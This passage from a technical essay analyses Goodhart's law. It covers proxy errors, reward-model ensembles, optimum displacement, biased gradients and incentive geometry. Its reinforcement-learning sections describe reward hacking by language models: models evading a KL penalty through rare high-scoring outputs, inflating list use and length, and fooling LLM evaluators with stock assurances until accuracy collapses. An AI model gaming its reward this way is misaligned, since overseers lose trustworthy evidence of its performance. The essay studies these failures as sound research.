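The word "catastrophic" overstates the result. With independent errors, selection never does worse than chance on average, so the loss is limited to the effort spent and the gain that milder selection would have kept. Keeping that gain can require very mild selection or a very accurate proxy, however. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives a rough rule for errors with power-law tails: selecting a fraction of options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where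 ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting any less than the top 48% can be counterproductive. Safely taking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Developers often try to limit the effect of reward-model errors by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is unreliable when scores are heavy-tailed. A model can make its average score arbitrarily high, while barely increasing the divergence, by behaving normally almost always and very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score.

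The reward models they tested did not seem to have this problem. The scores that one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 passages from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for adversarial text found only modestly higher scores, on extremely improbable passages. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though no search can cover every possible text. But the gold score fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption failed.

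### When the error depends on the true value

A reader of the 2023 post had made the same objection more broadly, using what amounts to an example of extremal Goodhart. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world full of smiling dummies. Such an error depends on which kind of option the optimiser has reached, so it does not behave like a random draw independent of the true value. Thomas and Kwa largely accept this, and they expect more elaborate plans to have more variable true values and to be harder to evaluate, which already breaks that independence.

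A slightly weaker assumption, that errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. The true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the proxy is perfect for the best and worst options. The chance that an option scores 10 because it is truly worth 10 is about 1 in 10²³. The chance that it is mediocre and has an error of 9 or more is a few in a million, so almost every high scorer is mediocre.

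Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value as 0. It is 1, because the mediocre options nearest to 1 need the least luck to score highly, but their conclusion still holds. At scores of 10 or more the average true value is about 0.6, and it never exceeds 1 however hard one selects. If every option had the larger error, the average would be about 2 and would keep growing. Making the proxy more accurate for the best options made the selected options worse, because excellent options lost the lucky errors they needed to compete with lucky mediocre ones.

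El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is longest where the true value is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected items goes to minus infinity. Checking the mean and variance of the errors at every true value would not reveal the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out how dependence changes the ordinary normal case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, with both means zero. Among options whose score exceeds a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

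m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4 and b = 1, independent errors give 0.8m. A covariance of 1, where the proxy tends to exaggerate differences, gives 0.71m, and a covariance of −1 gives m. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error. The ratio is then always positive, so dependence changes only the efficiency of selection. Without that assumption, the ratio can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point. Proxy B has this pattern above speed 5, where the machine's value falls while the overestimate grows.

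The largest errors can also belong to the worst options, as in one heavy-tailed case where true values are never negative and average 1. In one version, options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 for a random pick. In this family, a lighter-tailed error makes the average true value fall faster as the score threshold rises, because a given large error then indicates an even worse option. So tail weight alone does not determine the outcome when error and true value are not independent.

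### Averaging several judges

Since each trained model has its own fixed errors, an obvious remedy is to train several and average their scores. Suppose there are J judges, which may be reward models or language models that score answers. The error of each has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of two different judges have an average correlation of ρ. The calculation is the same as for repeated readings, except that the covariances no longer vanish. The summed errors contribute J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

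Var = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

For ten judges with ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average error is σ²(0.1 + 0.45) = 0.55σ². The typical error falls by only about a quarter, since √0.55 ≈ 0.74. Averaging two independent judges would reduce the variance slightly more, to 0.5σ².

| Number of judges | Variance of the average error, ρ = 0 | Variance of the average error, ρ = 0.5 |
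|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.5σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.505σ² |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.5σ² |

The part ρσ² never averages out. In the best-of-100 example above, the bound on the winner's overestimate was 15.2 for a single judge with σ = 5. Ten independent judges would lower it to 4.8, but ten judges with ρ = 0.5 would lower it only to 11.3.

Real judges appear to be at least this alike. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. In their separate test on school maths problems, using five judges instead of one reduced the overestimate of the winner by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1, but increased the share of correct picks by only 2.8 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the five scores picked correct answers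 no more often than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the results might differ with better candidates.

### Why agreement among judges proves little

It would be convenient if disagreement among the judges indicated how far to trust their average. Under the same assumptions, the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's mean is

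σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For the ten judges with ρ = 0.5, disagreement accounts for 0.45σ² of the total error variance σ², and the other 0.55σ² remains in the panel's average. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. If all ten judges made identical errors, they would agree perfectly, and their average would be no better than a single score.

No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can separate an error they all share from the true value. Suppose that all ten judges give long answers 2 extra points. The scores would be the same whether length is worthless and the judges share an error of 2, or long answers really are worth 2 points more and the judges are right. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any function h that averages zero over the candidates to the true value, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves every score unchanged.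 Identifying the shared error therefore requires information from outside the panel or an assumption about the error's form.

Outside information has errors too. If an auditor treats a stronger judge's scores as the truth, any independent noise in them looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. The estimate of 1.5 effective judges comes from such an audit, so the true number may be higher. Two outside judges with unrelated errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

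### Errors that survive an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues built their 25 reward models to test ensembles of five. In best-of-K selection on the summarising task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the original model 85.3% of the time when scored by a still larger reward model. Averaging five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%. Averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%, because more of the error cancels when the training runs differ more.

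Other errors remained when Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble as the reward in reinforcement learning. The share of an assistant's answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each task, every member of the ensemble rewarded the same pattern because they all extrapolated in the same way far from the training data.

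The errors that survived are not necessarily all structural. All the ensemble members learned from the same preference labels, so they shared any random errors in those labels, and averaging over new seeds cannot remove them. The judge that Eisenstein and colleagues used for scoring had also learned from those labels. When they switched to a language model that had never been trained on them, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse. Distinguishing shared random errors from a shared systematic error would require new labels, and if the labellers themselves favour lists, new labels from the same people would repeat the error.

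*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026), proves a theorem that covers both outcomes. It applies to a language model optimised, under a KL penalty, for the average score of n reward models with bounded scores, drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the language model's true performance approaches that of a model optimised for the process's expected reward, with a gap of order 1/√n. If the process is unbiased, its expected reward equals the true one, so the language model approaches the best achievable result. Otherwise, it approaches the result of optimising the biased reward.

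The 1/√n rate is the same as for averaging readings of a gauge, but n now counts whole training runs. The constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest possible score and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 5 billion, so the theorem is more useful for describing what ensembles converge to than for estimating how many models a developer needs.

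In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator model would reply "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write stock assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the answer repeatedly, and the evaluator accepted them.

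Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward curve became smoother, as expected with less idiosyncratic error, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. These were small models, and one of the four evaluators was the model in training, so a more varied or more capable panel might have delayed the collapse. They largely prevented it by adding outside information, showing the evaluator the correct answer in just 1% of the prompts.

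## How a missing mechanism moves the optimum, and when it does not

Once averaging has removed a proxy's random error, the proxy equals the true objective plus a fixed error e(x). The harm from this error depends more on how it varies across options than on its size. An error of 100 at every option does not change which one the optimiser chooses. The optimiser can still miss the best option when the error there is zero, because errors at other options can make one of them score higher.

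### How far the peak moves

At the true optimum x* the slope of f is zero, and at the proxy's peak x̂ the slope of f + e is zero. Let d = x̂ − x* be the displacement, and let h be the curvature (the second derivative) of f at x*, which is negative at a maximum. If d is small, the slope of f at x̂ is about h·d, and the slope of e there is about e′(x*) + e″(x*)·d. These must add up to zero, so

d ≈ −e′(x*) / (h + e″(x*))

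With several settings to choose at once, the slopes form a vector ∇e and the curvatures form matrices, H for f and ∇²e for the error. The same algebra gives

d ≈ −(H + ∇²e)⁻¹ ∇e(x*)

For the machine, h is −2. Proxy B's error is x²/2, which has slope 5 and curvature 1 at speed 5. The formula gives d = −5/(−2 + 1) = 5, which correctly puts the proxy's peak at speed 10. The answer is exact because both functions are quadratic.

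It is tempting to drop the error's own curvature, since people usually think of an error as a small push on a peak of fixed shape. That gives d = 5/2 = 2.5, a chosen speed of 7.5 and a regret of 6.25, when the true regret is 25. The missing wear pushes the peak to the right and also flattens it, and a flatter peak moves further for the same push. How much this matters depends on how much of the mechanism is missing:

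| Share of wear left out | Proxy's peak | Peak predicted without the error's curvature | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.56 | 5.5 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 7.14 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 8.33 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| 50% (proxy B) | 10 | 7.5 | 25 |

A proxy that omits a tenth of the wear is nearly harmless. If it omits more than half, its peak lies past the end of the dial and the optimiser stops at 10. If it omits all the wear, h + e″ is zero and the proxy is a straight line with no peak.

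The numerator of the fraction contains only the slope of the error. Suppose a third proxy has the error 2(x − 5). It is exactly right at speed 5 and wrong by only 2 at speeds 4 and 6, but its peak is at speed 6, with a regret of 1. When the error has no curvature, the regret near a smooth peak is about e′² / (2|h|), so the same slope causes more regret at a flat optimum than at a sharp one. If the machine's curvature were −0.2 instead of −2 and the dial were long enough, a slope of 2 would move the choice by 10, with a regret of 10.

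When settings interact, a proxy's error about one setting also shifts its optimum for the others. If the machine had a second dial for coolant, and needed more coolant at higher speeds, a proxy that was wrong only about speed would also give the wrong coolant setting.

The formula describes the peak nearest to x*, which may not be the proxy's highest peak. Suppose a gauge reads f correctly below speed 9 but reads 30 too high at 9 and above. Its error has no slope at speed 5, so the formula gives d = 0, and the proxy does still have a peak at 5. But the gauge reads 39 at speed 9, so an optimiser that searches all speeds will choose 9 and lose 16 in true value. A search that climbs in small steps from speed 4 would stop at 5, before reaching the faulty readings.

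### Errors that do no harm

The exact condition for the true best option to stay on top is that, for every other option x,

e(x) − e(x*) < f(x*) − f(x)

An optimiser using the proxy still finds the true best option if the proxy overrates each rival, relative to that option, by less than the rival's true shortfall. Proxy B fails this condition at speed 7, which it overrates by 12 relative to the best option when the true shortfall is only 4. A constant offset always satisfies the condition because it shifts every option's score equally.

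Constant offsets are convenient for testing algorithms, but they can mislead. Taylor, Louis and Mocko (2025), in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation*, criticise an engineering test problem that uses one. Its accurate, computationally demanding model is (x − 1)², and its less demanding one is (x − 1)² + 0.3. The aim is to minimise, and both models have their minimum at x = 1. They argue that fidelity (how closely a simulation reproduces the real system) normally varies across the range of inputs, so a designer would not meet a constant error in practice. Such a test shows only how an optimiser performs when the error leaves the optimum in place.

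As a more realistic test, they propose approximating sin x by Taylor series, polynomials that match a function's value and derivatives at one point. The aim is to maximise sin x between 0 and π, where the true peak is at 1.57. The straight line that matches the sine at x = 1 is accurate nearby but keeps rising, so its maximum is at π, where the sine is 0. Adding the next term, which accounts for curvature, puts the peak at 1.64, where the sine is 0.997. This approximation is still off by up to 0.12 between 0 and π, but it includes the curvature that makes the sine stop rising and fall, which is the mechanism the straight line lacks.

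Any increasing transformation of f is also harmless. If the owner's score is 2f, its error at each speed equals f. The error is therefore largest at the best speed, where it is 25, but the score still ranks the speeds correctly. This agrees with the displacement formula, because an error that depends on x only through f has zero slope wherever f does. The rule can fail when outcomes are random and the proxy transforms them before averaging. Suppose one speed yields 0 or 20 with equal chance and another always yields 9. The first has the higher average, 10 against 9, but a proxy that averages the square roots of the outcomes scores the second higher, 3 against 2.24. For such proxies, the only transformations that are safe in general are those that multiply by a positive constant and add any constant.

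Limits on the available choices can also keep a missing mechanism from moving the optimum. If a safety stop kept the machine at speed 4 or below, proxy B and the true objective would both be highest at 4, so leaving out wear would not change the chosen speed. A verifier that lacks a rule can be harmless for a similar reason, if breaking the rule never increases a model's reward.

Ordinary measures of accuracy do not reliably show whether a missing mechanism has moved the optimum. Taylor and colleagues examine a fidelity score that compares the mean and spread of a model's outputs with those of a trusted reference. They point out that y = x and y = −x can produce identical distributions when x is random. Such a score would rate them as equivalent, although the best option under one is the worst under the other. The paper also compares two models of a coin toss, one right half the time and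 one right 20% of the time. The second is more informative, because anyone who knows its record can bet the other way. Similarly, someone who knows that a proxy reliably reverses the ranking of options can recover the true ranking by inverting it.

### How much a given error can cost

The optimiser chose x̂, so f(x̂) + e(x̂) is at least f(x*) + e(x*). Rearranging gives

regret = f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*)

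Regret is never more than the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen option relative to the best one. If the error lies between −ε and ε everywhere, that amount is at most 2ε, which is the bound from Sienicki and Sienicki. The bound cannot be improved without further information. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 2.1, and the proxy underrates the first by 4 and overrates the second by 4. Their scores are then 6 and 6.1, so the optimiser chooses the second, and the regret is 7.9, just under 2 × 4.

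The sharper bound from Buckman and colleagues takes one more step. For any option x at all, g(x̂) ≥ g(x), and therefore

regret = [f(x*) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)] ≤ [f(x*) − g(x)] + max(g − f)

Since x is free, one can pick whichever option makes the first bracket smallest, and that gives the min term of the bound.

With the eleven whole-numbered speeds, one overestimate can lose the owner much more than many underestimates. Suppose one proxy scores speed 4 correctly at 24 and every other speed at 0. Its average error is 12.8, but the optimiser picks speed 4, so the owner gets 24 instead of the best possible 25. Suppose another proxy is correct except that it scores speed 10 at 26 instead of 0. Its average error is only 2.4, but the optimiser picks speed 10, so the owner gets 0 instead of 25.

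Buckman and colleagues argue that in practice the harmful kind of mistake is more likely. They study an agent that must learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed set of recorded data. A huge number of the possible policies are bad and very few are good, and the data contain little information about most of them. Estimation errors will then make some of the many bad policies look excellent, and the optimiser picks one of those. Recording more of an expert's behaviour improves the estimate for the expert's policy but does little to improve the estimates for the others.

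Their remedy is pessimism, which subtracts from each option's score an allowance for how wrong that score could be. If the allowances are large enough, no option is overrated and the maximum no longer appears in the bound. An owner who has tested speeds 0 to 4 and treats every other speed as possibly worthless picks speed 4 and loses only 1. But pessimism can rule out the optimum. One variety, which penalises any departure from the behaviour that produced the data, may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

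### Attributes left out of the objective

These bounds take the error as given. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, instead study what happens when a proxy leaves out some of the things that matter. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. The proxy rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and increasing any attribute always uses up some of the constraint's slack. Each attribute has a minimum value.

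Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the resulting slack in the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the score, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Take each attribute to have a minimum of 0, and suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being:

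| | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy's optimum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the optimiser moves steadily along the limit, utility rises to its maximum and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the example and found that utility rose and then fell for every pair of attributes that the proxy might count.

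Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster, as they acknowledge, and here the loss is 5.9 out of 20. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns but the resources needed to increase it do not shrink towards zero. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any chosen level, whatever algorithm the optimiser uses. The recommender's attributes cannot fall below zero, so it fails the second condition. The sum of squares could not serve as the constraint below zero anyway, because a more negative attribute would use up more of it.

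The model's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that all attributes compete for the same resource. If community well-being rose whenever engagement quality did, leaving well-being out of the proxy would do little harm. But competition is common wherever time, money or attention is limited, and giving up an attribute that the proxy omits then lowers the score least. The model also covers only complete omission, so it doesn't apply to Proxy B, which counts half the wear.

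The same model explains the early gains. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility that an extra unit brings, divided by how much of the constraint that unit uses. In the example this is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, when the designers chose the proxy, it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for the other two, so moving resources from the second pair to the first raises utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes gives real improvement near the starting state, provided the optimiser doesn't waste resources. The guarantee ends when the sensitivities become equal. In this example that happens when all four attributes are at level 5, which is also where utility peaks.

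### Climbing with a biased slope

Many optimisers never compare whole options. They measure the slope where they stand and take a step uphill, so an error in the slope affects them directly. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analyse this for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most neural networks. They minimise, but with the signs reversed their rule is

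xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ(∇f(xₜ) + b(xₜ) + nₜ)

where γ is the step size, nₜ is fresh noise with mean zero and b is the bias, which stays the same whenever the search returns to the same point. They assume that

|b|² ≤ m|∇f|² + ζ²

with m below 1. The first term is a bias in proportion to the true slope, and the second is a bias that may remain when the true slope is zero.

If ζ is zero, the search can still reach the true optimum. The bias is smaller than the slope, so it can't reverse the search's direction, and it is zero at the peak, where the slope is zero. A meter that always showed 60% of the machine's slope would slow the owner down but still bring them to speed 5. Engineers deliberately use a biased estimate of this kind when they train a model on many computers. To save communication, each computer sends only the k largest of the d numbers in its gradient, which gives an m of at most 1 − k/d.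 Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier on 1% of the numbers in each gradient, and it reached the same training error as with full gradients, though more slowly.

If ζ is not zero, a floor remains. Suppose the slope grows with distance from the optimum, so that |∇f|² is at least 2μ times the regret. After many steps the expected regret is then at most

(ζ² + γLσ²) / (2μ(1 − m))

where σ² measures the noise and L is the greatest curvature. Smaller steps shrink the noise term as far as one likes, at the cost of more steps. They do nothing to ζ². For the machine μ is 2, so a slope meter that reads 2 too high has a floor of 4/4 = 1, which is exactly the regret at speed 6, where that search settles.

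In experiments on a ten-dimensional test function, the smaller of two constant biases made a visible difference only when there was no noise. With noise and a fixed step size, the noise determined the error floor and hid the effect of the bias. A developer who sees a training curve level off therefore can't assume that noise is the only cause. Reducing the step size helps identify the cause, because a floor due to bias does not move.

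A constant bias can also drive the search far from the optimum. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a function whose sides have a constant slope of 1. A bias of 2 against that slope outweighs it everywhere, so the search moves away indefinitely, whatever the step size. This does not happen with the machine, because its slope steepens away from the peak and balances a bias of 2 at a distance of 1.

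Proxy B combines both situations. Its bias in the slope is x. Below speed 5, the bias points the same way as the true slope, so even a large bias only makes the search climb faster. Between 5 and 10, the true slope is downhill, but the bias is larger, so the search keeps increasing the speed. It stops at speed 10, where the bias and the true slope cancel.

### Distorted incentives as an angle

With more than one setting, the direction of the bias matters as well as its size. Economists worked this out for employees' bonuses. In 1992 the retailer Sears abolished a scheme that paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics had misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and California officials were preparing to close the business across the state. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) includes this among several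 cases where measured performance and real contribution differ.

The standard analysis descends from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which an employer either has several tasks for a worker or has one task with several dimensions. The economist George Baker developed a version in 2000 and 2002 that isolates distortion, and Gibbons gives a simple form of it. The worker puts effort a₁ and a₂ into two tasks, at a personal cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂². The true contribution and the performance measure are

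f = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂  and  g = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

The employer pays a salary plus b for each unit of g. A worker who doesn't mind risk then chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The bonus rate that makes the total surplus, contribution minus effort cost, as large as possible is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²) = (|f|/|g|) cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), and θ is the angle between them. The ratio |f|/|g| is a matter of units. The cosine measures alignment.

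Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 on either task, but raises the measure by 3 on the first task and by nothing on the second. With a bonus rate of 1, the worker puts 3 units of effort into the first task. The contribution is 3 and the effort costs 4.5, so the total surplus is lower than with no bonus. The best rate is one third, which yields a surplus of ½. The surplus would be 1 if the worker put one unit into each task, but no bonus rate can achieve this because effort on the second task never raises the measure.

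The displacement formula gives the same result. The worker maximises b times the measure instead of the contribution, so the error has the constant vector slope bg − f, and effort is displaced by that amount. Changing b changes the length of bg but not its direction, so the smallest displacement the employer can achieve has length |f| sin θ, which loses a share sin²θ of the best possible surplus. A measure 45° away from the true objective loses half of the surplus, and one 10° away loses 3%.

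Noise enters separately. If the worker dislikes risk, a noisy bonus is worth less to them, and the employer has to make up the difference. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the surplus is then

best possible surplus × cos²θ × 1/(1 + kσ²/|g|²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and k is the strength of the worker's dislike of risk. More precise measurement raises the last factor towards 1 and leaves the cosine alone.

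Gibbons, following Baker, concludes that alignment is more important than noise. A good measure induces valuable actions, and its correlation with true value is a poor guide to whether it does. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the same business cycle affects both, while a bonus on earnings still leads managers to neglect the long run. The point about correlation is sound, but alignment ranks above noise only because Gibbons assumes that workers are indifferent to risk. In the formula above, either fault can lose more of the surplus. A perfectly aligned measure, with f and g both equal to (1, 1), preserves two thirds of the surplus when kσ² is 1 and one third when kσ² is 4. A noiseless measure at 45° preserves half, so it is worse than the aligned measure in the first case and better in the second.

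The angle can be misleading when tasks affect each other. In an example from Budde, only the first task has value but the measure rewards both equally, which gives an angle of 45° and a cos²θ of ½. Effort on either task makes the other easier, so the employer wants some of the second task done too. Redefining the tasks so that they are independent and equally difficult shows that the measure preserves ¾ of the surplus. If the worker is sufficiently risk-averse, this distorted measure is even better than an undistorted one with half the noise variance. The loss from distortion depends on how far the actions move, and therefore on how difficult the tasks are as well as on the measure.

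An employer can also cancel a distortion instead of removing it. Chaigneau (2026) shows in a theoretical model that firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences favour whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then pay strong bonuses on what it measures well and rely on the manager's preferences for the rest. Chaigneau suggests this is one reason some companies committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who care about those goals, yet tie little of their pay to them. In the displacement formula, the errors from the bonuses and from the manager's preferences have opposite slopes, and only the sum of the slopes moves the optimum.

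### Angles between rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) applies the same geometry to agents that learn by maximising a reward. It represents a policy as a vector of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the dot product of this vector and the vector of rewards for each action in each state. The achievable frequency vectors fill a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, so maximising reward means moving as far as possible in the direction of the reward vector while staying inside that shape.

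Two rewards can be compared by removing any part that no policy can influence and then taking the angle between what remains. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order. If it is below 90°, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until the search hits a face of the feasible set. The search then moves along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

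A two-task example shows both stages. An agent can spend up to one hour a day on each task. The true reward per hour is 1 for the first task and −0.2 for the second, while the proxy reward is 1 and 0.5, so the two reward vectors are about 38° apart. If the agent starts with no time on either task, steepest ascent on the proxy adds half an hour of the second task for every hour of the first. When the first task reaches its limit, the true reward has risen to 0.9. After that, only time on the second task can increase, and the true reward falls to 0.8 by the time that task reaches its limit. The best policy spends an hour on the first task and none on the second, for a true reward of 1.

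Corners can also make small errors in a proxy's direction harmless, which cannot happen with the smooth costs in Baker's model. If the proxy's value for the second task were −0.01 an hour, the proxy would be about 11° away from the true reward, but optimising it would still give exactly the right policy. As that value rises through zero, the optimum jumps to a different corner. Optimising a slightly wrong proxy can therefore lose no true reward in one problem and a lot in a similar-looking one.

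Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls by generating many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew two rewards at random, called one the true reward, and made a series of proxies by gradually blending the true reward into the other. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. They calculated policies directly from the known rules of each environment, so sampling noise did not affect the results. The other 80.7% are not all successes, because a true reward that never falls can still level off well below its maximum. Randomly blended rewards are also a rough guide to designers' actual mistakes, which may be easier or harder for an agent to exploit.

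The geometry also yields a stopping rule for a designer who is confident that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls from each stretch of the search to the next. The rule is to stop when this gain drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, because from that point some true reward within the angle would start to fall. In the two-task example, the threshold is 0.69 and the gain is 1.12 on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second, so the agent stops at the turn and keeps 0.9.

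In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against reward functions that could have been the true one but weren't. For example, if the second task were really worth +0.1 an hour, which is also within 38° of the proxy, stopping at the turn would miss a gain from 1.05 to 1.10. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. The rule also depends on θ being large enough. A designer who underestimates θ may get no protection, and θ cannot be determined from the proxy's scores alone.

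## Why more data does not supply a missing mechanism

An obvious response to a biased proxy is to fit it to data. Suppose the owner of the machine isn't sure that each unit of speed earns 10, and replaces the 10 in proxy B with an unknown price p. The formula becomes px − x²/2, which still includes only half the wear. The owner then estimates p from proxy A readings at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With enough readings, least squares picks the p that brings the formula closest to the true values:

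p = 10 − Σx³/(2Σx²) = 10 − 100/60 = 8.33

The fitted price is p = 8.33, below the true price of 10. The lower price makes up for some of the missing wear at the tested speeds, so the fit looks good there, with errors of at most 1.33, compared with 8 before. But the formula peaks at x = p, so the optimiser chooses speed 8.33 and loses 11.1.

With n readings at each speed, the standard error of p is 5/√(30n). After 100 readings per speed, the owner would report a price of 8.33 with a standard error of 0.09, although the true price is 18 standard errors away. After 10,000 readings per speed, the estimate is still 8.33, but the standard error has fallen to 0.009.

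Readings from other speeds do change the answer. With all eleven whole-numbered speeds, the estimate is 6.07 and the regret is only 1.1. An owner who learned and used the true price would do worst, because the formula's peak would return to speed 10. When a model lacks a mechanism, the true value of a parameter may not be the best one to use.

In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White worked out how estimates behave when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can match reality. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) explains that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a "pseudo-true value", which minimises the KL divergence between the model and the process that generates the data. With normal noise of constant variance, this is the least-squares fit. White also derived a standard error that remains valid when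 the model is wrong, but it measures uncertainty about the pseudo-true value, so it too shrinks to zero around the wrong value as data accumulate.

### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan made a different machine the standard example in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). It turns effort x into work, and the model is a straight line, work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before any losses. The true β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and the like, so it delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk based partly on that paper, gives these estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets:

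| Number of readings | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The estimate of 0.656 is almost right only by luck, and the larger sample from the same range gives a less accurate one. In the last column, the estimate from 91 readings is 17 standard deviations from the truth. The three limits differ because friction takes a larger share of the work at higher effort. Wilkinson and Lanyon mention such conflicts between datasets as a symptom of misspecification, but small samples can hide them. With 11 readings, the estimates from the lowest and highest ranges agree within their margins.

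O'Hagan's second example is about locating a peak. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Its true temperature at time t is 10t/(1 + t²/10)^1.5, which peaks at 12.2 when t = 2.24. The model wrongly assumes exponential cooling. O'Hagan fitted it to 91 readings from each of three periods. The last column below is calculated from the true curve.

| Period of the readings | Estimated time of peak | Predicted peak temperature | True temperature at the estimated time |
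|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 (0.47) | 19.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 (0.13) | 14.8 | 10.3 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 (0.04) | 11.9 | 12.1 |

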